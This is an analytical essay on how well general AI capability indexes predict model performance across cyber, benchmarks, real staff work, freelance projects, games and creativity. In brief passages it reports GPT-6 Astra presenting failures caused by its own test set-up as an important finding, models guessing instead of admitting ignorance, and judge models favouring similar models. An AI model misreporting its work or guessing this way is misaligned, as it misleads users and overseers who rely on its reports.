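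Open-weight models seem to lag closed models by more than three months in cybersecurity. If they were just closed models with a three-month delay, the lag would be the same in every field. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, on which GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model in October. Its score of 160 is between those of GPT-5.4 (157), from March, and GPT-5.5 (162), from April. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 171.

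The two lags come from different indexes, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights only after Barry's comparison. A fairer comparison for the cybersecurity lag is the lag on Epoch AI's general index, which averaged four months between January and May 2026. The difference is then two or three months, and even that may be too large. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

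The lag also depends on whether the tests are public. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on eight private benchmarks, but only 4 to 6 months on nine public ones. Developers can prepare models for public tests, so the lag in one field might be longer partly because more of its tests are private.

### Equal totals, different profiles

Models with nearly equal overall scores can have different strengths. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Both scores had risen by two or three points by late October. Astra set a record of 170 on the maths index, but scored 164 on the software engineering index, where Fable scored 167. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to have the same weakness. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan,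 Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first overall on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, but calls it bad at software engineering.

The leading models differ far more in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. The firm then takes the questions that a model did not get right and calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. In autumn 2026 the results were:

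| Model | Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

If two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, one that guesses on 4% of the rest will give about 2 wrong answers, and one that guesses on 59% of the rest will give about 24. A test that counts only correct answers would give them the same score.

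This difference hardly affects overall index scores. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) quotes Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index scores of 58 for Opus 5.5, which guesses far more often, and 53 for Argon. Only 5% of that index rewards not guessing. If that part depended only on the guessing rate, the 46-point difference in guessing would change the gap between their totals by about 2 points. How often a model guesses probably depends more on what its developer rewarded in training than on how capable it is, which would explain why such close competitors differ so much.

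### Krakauer's falling first component

If families are specialising, benchmarks should agree less about which models are best, and the first principal component should explain less of the variance. Krakauer looked for this by dividing models into four periods and analysing each separately, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and the programming test HumanEval:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
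|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

With GPQA Diamond as a fifth test, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third. In Krakauer's account, the general factor peaked when every company was training bigger models on more data, then weakened as developers turned to code-specialised training, tools and, in the last period, models that reason at length, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models do especially well at MATH, while older models hold up better on tests of recall and routine procedure.

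The 64% figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. With four models, a correlation of 0.43 between two tests has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 0.98. If four models' scores on four tests were completely unrelated, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer accepts that the last period has too few models for a statistical test and calls its second factor only suggestive.

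Krakauer's eigenvalue of 1.88 for that second factor is also too high. The first component's 64% corresponds to an eigenvalue of 2.56, which would bring the sum of the two to 4.44, but all four eigenvalues can't add up to more than 4. For the other periods, the second eigenvalues Krakauer gives are n/(n − 1) times those in the appendix, where n is the number of models. Dividing 1.88 by the same factor gives about 1.41 for the last period.

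The fall between the second and third periods is based on 8 models in the second and 7 in the third. With samples this small, a drop in the correlation between one pair of tests from 0.90 to 0.73 is less than one standard error. Parallel analysis keeps one factor in both periods, and the second factor is well below the cutoff.

Krakauer also pooled the models, adding them one at a time in order of release. On the four tests, the first component's share never fell below 90%. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. A test for a change in this series gave a p-value of 0.004, but each value uses almost the same models as the one before it, and Krakauer warns that the test does not separate a trend over time from a change in structure. The pooled share stays high largely because the weak early models remain in the table.

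### How the share can fall without specialisation

Krakauer argues that the fall from 92% to 77% must reflect real divergence, because within a period there is little time for all scores to rise together. But the second period lasted 13 months and the third only six. Scores were rising by 9 to 34 points a year, depending on the test, so the second period contained about twice as much of the shared trend. It also included models as far apart as Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.

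A narrower range of ability is enough to produce a fall of this size. Suppose that a model's score on each of four tests is its general ability plus a part specific to that test, and that the specific parts always have a standard deviation of 3 points. The first component's share is then (1 + 3r) / 4, where r is the correlation between any two tests:

| Standard deviation of general ability | Correlation between tests | First component's share |
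|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 0.90 | 92.5% |
| 4.5 points | 0.69 | 76.9% |
| 3 points | 0.50 | 62.5% |

These shares are close to Krakauer's 92%, 77% and 64%, although the invented models are equally specialised in every row and only the range of their general ability changes.

Saturated tests have a similar effect. Once all the models score near a test's ceiling, the remaining differences are mostly luck and errors in the answer key. If that happens to one of the four tests in the first row, so that it no longer correlates with the others, the share falls from 92.5% to 70%. If it happens to two, the share falls to 47.5%. Average scores on Krakauer's five tests rose from 59% in the second period to 80% in the third, so saturation may have caused some of the fall.

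Krakauer looked for specialisation more directly by removing the first component and correlating the residuals. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer concludes that gains in one skill come at the expense of another. But the calculation itself forces the average to about −1/4, because the five tests have nearly equal weights and each model's residuals must therefore add up to about zero. The individual pairs are more informative. GSM8K and GPQA had a residual correlation of −0.74 in the second period and −0.77 in the third, which suggests a lasting contrast between routine arithmetic and hard science. The correlation between MATH and GPQA fell from 0.92 to 0.13, but with seven models in each period, this could be a real change or chance.

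Krakauer's most prominent evidence that the general factor changed is that adding DeepSeek-V3 to the five-test table rotated the factor's weights by 6.4 degrees. This rotation is large compared with the other steps but small in absolute terms, since the weights before and after have a similarity of 0.994, where 1 means identical. Removing DeepSeek-V3 from the full table moved the weights by almost as much.

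Krakauer's results are therefore compatible with growing specialisation but don't establish it. A better test would use benchmarks hard enough for every model and track how far scores depart from what general ability predicts. In the invented example, these departures stay at 3 points throughout.

### The same wrong answers

Two studies from 2025 compared models answer by answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. This avoids a problem with overall agreement, which is always high between two accurate models because they mostly choose the right answer.

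| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by 7 percentage points on the leaderboard and 2 on HELM, after controls for accuracy and other features. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models of average accuracy from different companies would choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and two models one standard deviation above average about 74%. The pair that agreed most, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

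Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity over all questions and subtracted the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right should agree on about 65% of them (0.8² + 0.2²/3) if the models are unrelated. If they agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also captures differences in confidence.

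Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy. They compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band, so that copies and successors would not inflate the result. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and within individual subjects. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably isn't the main cause of the trend. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions.

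Models can share errors because of how the test questions are written, even if they have no flaws in common. Both studies assume that unrelated models would spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, but test writers often include one that is especially tempting. If one of three wrong options attracts three quarters of all mistakes, two unrelated models that both answer wrongly will choose the same option about 59% of the time, which is almost the HELM average.

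Errors in the answer key could also make more accurate models look more alike. Suppose two models are both marked wrong on 100 questions, but the key is wrong on 10 of these and both models gave the true answer. If they also gave the same answer on half of the other 90, they agree on 55% of the 100. Now suppose two better models are both marked wrong on only 30 questions, including the same 10. If they also agree on half of the other 20, their agreement is 67%, even though their real mistakes are no more alike.

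Both studies compare more and less accurate models on multiple-choice questions, rather than following model families over time. Nearly all the models date from early 2025 or before. The idea that newer families make more similar mistakes is an inference from newer models' higher accuracy. The 14-model routing study shows that recent models still don't all fail the same questions.

This is compatible with Krakauer's findings, even if specialisation really is growing. Krakauer's correlations depend on which models do better on which benchmarks, and two models can do better on different benchmarks while choosing the same wrong option on the questions they both miss.

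Shared mistakes matter when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama had scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%.

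They also matter when many organisations rely on models for the same decision. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the models' rankings had been unrelated.

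## Whether a general score predicts new kinds of task

People often want to use a model for work that no benchmark covers. To find out whether its general score predicts how well it will do such work, testers would need a kind of task that nobody has benchmarked and no developer has trained for. They would give the task to a range of models and check whether the models rank in the order their general scores predict. Predicting results on a new kind of task is harder than predicting one existing benchmark from others, because there are no earlier results on the task to learn from.

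### Predicting the order and predicting the level

A general score could put models in the right order on a new task without showing how often any of them will succeed. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model's expected score depends on α(C − D). Testers know the model's capability, C, in advance, but they can't know the task's difficulty, D, or its slope, α, until some models have tried it. The table shows expected scores on two invented tasks, both with a slope of 0.15 but with difficulties of 155 and 180:

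| Index value | Easier new task | Harder new task |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 68% | 5% |
| 165 | 82% | 10% |
| 170 | 90% | 18% |

The models rank in the same order on both tasks. Someone who knew only their index values could choose the best of the three, but couldn't tell whether it would succeed nine times in ten or less than one time in five.

### Why a clean test is hard to run

Outsiders rarely know what a model has trained on. Companies now spend billions of dollars on training data, and Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) notes that this makes the data's limits harder to work out. A tester can invent a task or pick an obscure one, but a developer may have bought training data for a similar task.

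Burnham's other difficulty was that tests attract more attention when leading models do badly on them, which can make general scores look less useful than they are. Suppose researchers test the same six models on 20 new tasks, each with a true correlation of 0.7 with general capability. With so few models, the measured correlations will vary widely, and the lowest will typically be around −0.2. If only that task becomes well known, readers will conclude that general scores predict nothing. Developers may then train for the task, and it will no longer count as a new kind of task.

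A general score also predicts the ranking of the leading models on a new task less reliably. These models are close in general ability, so their order depends more on their particular strengths and on luck.

### Epoch AI's own staff work

One way to get unfamiliar tasks is to take them from inside an organisation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's employees do regularly. According to Mantell and Stewart, six models had one attempt at each of 11 tasks, with no human help. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get.

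The researchers graded the work against a list of requirements for each task, based on the standards they apply to people. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead in October with an average of 65%, which roughly fits their general scores of 166 and 169 on the index. Open-weight models, which also score lower on the index, struggled even with well-defined tasks.

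This is only a rough check of the order. If a model's scores varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 6 points. Two models could differ by 10 points by chance alone.

The index was a weaker guide to how good the models' work would be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, yet every piece of work in Epoch AI's test would have needed revision or been unacceptable. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but designed a chart too cluttered to read easily.

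Models that score 65% may be meeting the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean they can do 65% of the work. They may even produce almost no acceptable work if it has to meet every requirement. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently. With a 65% chance on each, it would almost never meet all 20. With a 95% chance, it would meet them all 36% of the time, and with a 99% chance, 82% of the time. Models' usefulness could therefore stay near zero through years of steady progress and then rise quickly.

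The choice of tasks also lowers the score. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The 65% is therefore an average over work that models can't yet do reliably, and it will understate their progress if the researchers keep removing tasks that models learn to do well.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two at the top of the index. None met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 fell short of it even though its index value was eight points higher than Fable 5.1's, a gain equal to about seven months of progress at the recent rate.

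Some users have noticed similar failures in judgement. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. Most benchmark tasks specify exactly what is required, so they would hardly detect this weakness.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index allows a closer comparison because its results cover models with a wide range of general scores. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 freelance projects, such as redesigning a ring, animating an advertisement and drawing a floor plan. Human evaluators compare each model's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good.

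Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results up to July 2026. Anthropic published the newest ones in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The table sets some of them beside values on Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 1.25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.7 | 2.5% |
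| GPT-5.5 | 158.2 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | about 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% |

The two measures rank the models in almost the same order. Fable 5.2 leads on both, and Opus 5.5 and Astra tie on both. The two oldest models differ by only three projects, so their order means little.

Fable 5.2's five-point lead on the index can explain why it completes twice as many freelance projects as the other two models. On the index's logistic curve, the results of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra imply a slope of about 0.13 and a project difficulty of about 179. The curve then predicts that Fable 5.2, at 174, would complete 34% of the projects. It completed 41.3%, and with 240 projects, chance could explain the difference.

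The same curve helps explain why some users barely notice the gap. With a slope of 0.13, five more index points raise a 21% success rate to 34%, but a 95% success rate only to 97%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

This calculation is weaker evidence than a forecast made before the test. Ruan and colleagues did make forecasts in advance, but only for tasks that older models had already taken. The index values in the table date from different months, and Epoch AI revises them. The test conditions also changed. By July, models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts, so some of the improvement since Gemini 3 Pro may come from better tools.

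Freelance work was also not a new kind of task by November 2026, because the benchmark had been public for a year and developers had strong commercial reasons to train models for such work. The agreement could therefore come from a general ability or from developers improving everything at once.

A general score is also little help in predicting which projects a model will complete. Measures such as METR's time horizon are based on the assumption that work that takes people longer is harder for AI. But on the Remote Labor Index, success rates did not fall as the time a person would need rose. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

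The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, which shows how a measure can rank models accurately but get their success rates wrong. The researchers adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on the average success rate of four older systems, about 3%. They then applied it to two newer models. The judge still ranked all the models nearly as people did, with a correlation of 0.90, but it gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Claude Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. To grade the work properly, the judge had to operate professional software, which the models themselves do badly.

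### New questions of a familiar kind

Between an existing benchmark and a wholly new kind of task lies a new set of questions on the same kind of work. Mercor, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, extended GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, with tasks it keeps private. Its leaderboard shows five models' scores on both versions:

| Model | Public GDPval | Private extension | Drop in points |
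|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 ranks last on the public version and first on the private one, and the rank correlation between the two versions is −0.2. This figure is very imprecise because it comes from only five models, and four of the public scores lie within 1.5 points of one another. But the private ranking agrees better than the public one with the July results on freelance projects, where Fable 5 completed 15.8% and Opus 4.8 completed 8.3%. A different test of hard, realistic work can therefore predict results on new tasks better than a familiar benchmark of the same kind as those tasks.

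The private tasks may be harder than the public ones, so the drops in score don't show how much familiarity raised the public scores. The differences between models' drops are better evidence of familiarity, though harder tasks could also separate models that had similar scores near the top of the public test.

### Games that models are unlikely to know

Unfamiliar tasks are easier to find among games. Epoch AI's researchers had models play *Slay the Spire*, a card-based strategy game released nearly a decade ago, and then its 2026 sequel, which models know much less about. According to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its runs at the original's hardest setting and GPT-6 Astra won 17%, while the other models tested won almost none. Astra won 35% at the sequel's hardest setting.

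Astra's two win rates are not directly comparable, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, but each can be compared with that of the best human players. They win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and 95% in the sequel. Astra trails them by 3.3 in log-odds in the original and by 3.6 in the sequel. By this rough measure, knowing less about the newer game hurt Astra only a little. But the two games are closely related, so skill at one could easily carry over to the other.

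*Earthborne Rangers*, a board game about exploring a wilderness, is a stricter test. Epoch AI chose it because it is obscure, depends little on vision and rewards both planning and careful play. Models received the rules and a list of the cards, then played the opening part of the game 10 or 30 times. Epoch AI told them that only the last fifth of their games would count, so they could use the earlier ones to learn.

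The models hardly improved. An experienced human player achieved 20 of the 21 objectives, and the models stayed far below that. One measure of tactical skill was the damage a player takes each round, where lower is better. The expert averaged 0.6 and random play averaged 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 2.1, about halfway between. With a strategy guide written by an experienced player, the models achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, although Epoch AI later found that more specific instructions helped more.

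The order of the models partly followed their general scores. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, which were about a year older. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 may be about as good as GPT-5.5, although it scores four or five points lower on the index. Epoch AI concludes that models remain limited by what they have trained on. Since the human figure comes from one expert, the results don't show that models are worse than beginners. Epoch AI guesses beginners would achieve 0 to 8 objectives, and expects the models to beat many of them on the first attempt.

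How testers connect a model to a game can affect the score more than which model they choose. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. The news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. A general score can't predict how well a model will do on a new task if the result depends this much on the set-up.

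### Research and specialist work

Another way to make a task new is to use a discovery that came after a model's training. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to find a training technique as good as one published in a paper the models had never seen. The published technique lets a model teach itself from its past mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's performance gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test measures how well models do on one research problem, so it can't establish how they rank at research in general.

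GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index, also leads on GDPx, a benchmark of professional tasks. But *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best score was only 12% when the benchmark came out in early November. Knowing only that a model was the best available would not have been enough to predict such low scores.

### Basic cognitive tests

Instead of harder work, researchers can try abilities that ordinary benchmarks leave out. After finding that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 a battery called NeuroCognition, adapted from three tests that psychologists use on people:

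- in Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out the pattern in a grid and fills the empty cell
- in a memory test, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening ones already ruled out
- in a card-sorting test, the test-taker has to discover a hidden rule from feedback and notice when it changes.

Across ten models, the average score on the battery correlated at 0.86 with the average score on 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.50 to 0.97. General capability therefore predicts how models rank on the battery as a whole, though perhaps only moderately well.

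It is less clear how well general capability predicts single tests. Its correlation with the picture version of the matrices was 0.09, but the interval runs from −0.57 to 0.68, so the true correlation could be fairly strong. The same test correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, across the six models with scores on both. This is consistent with a separate visual reasoning ability, but six models are too few to establish one.

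Models' level of performance was harder to predict, especially from human performance. People solved 81% of the picture matrices and about 44% of a text version, while models did better with text. In the memory test, people who could see a record of their past moves scored 0.98 out of 1, but several models scored near zero on the hard picture version even with the same record. Adding a text description to the pictures raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99 in one condition, so its main difficulty there was probably reading the picture.

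Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse on roughly the same versions of the tests that people found harder. For the other eight models, the correlation with human difficulty was near zero or negative, so a person's sense of which new tasks are easy would be a poor guide to how those models would do.

### A general factor in creativity

Creative work is further from most standard benchmarks because it has many good answers and no answer key. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) searched 3,101 papers for tests of AI creativity and ran 83 models on 67 text-based tests. It averaged the results within six areas: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language and humour.

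One factor explained 81.5% of the variance across the six areas, which implies an average correlation of about 0.78 between them. Models still differed in their strengths. Kimi K2.5, for example, ranked higher in problem solving than overall. In an earlier collection of nine tasks and 17 models, correlations were stronger within areas of creativity than between them. But Beaty and colleagues averaged many tests per area, which removes much of what is peculiar to each test.

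Beaty and colleagues find that the creativity factor is separable from general knowledge and reasoning but correlates with both, so a general score gives some information about creative work. To measure reasoning on its own, they used puzzles about letter sequences in a shuffled alphabet, which a model can't solve by recalling familiar sequences.

A factor can remain after this kind of adjustment even if it reflects only general ability. Suppose that general ability alone makes two areas of creativity correlate at 0.8, and that the reasoning puzzles correlate with general ability at 0.8. Adjusting for the puzzles still leaves a correlation of 0.59 between the two areas, because the puzzles measure general ability imperfectly. To show that creativity is separate from general ability, researchers would need several good measures of reasoning, or tasks on which models with equal general scores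 consistently differ.

Grading could also create some of the common factor. Language models judged the answers on 24 of the benchmarks. Beaty and colleagues corrected for how strict each judge was, but that correction can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as scoring polished prose higher.

An experiment that compared each model with itself gives better evidence that these tests measure something besides reasoning. Telling a model to be creative raised its scores far more than turning on its extended reasoning did. How well a model does on creative work therefore depends partly on what the user asks for, which its general score can't reflect.
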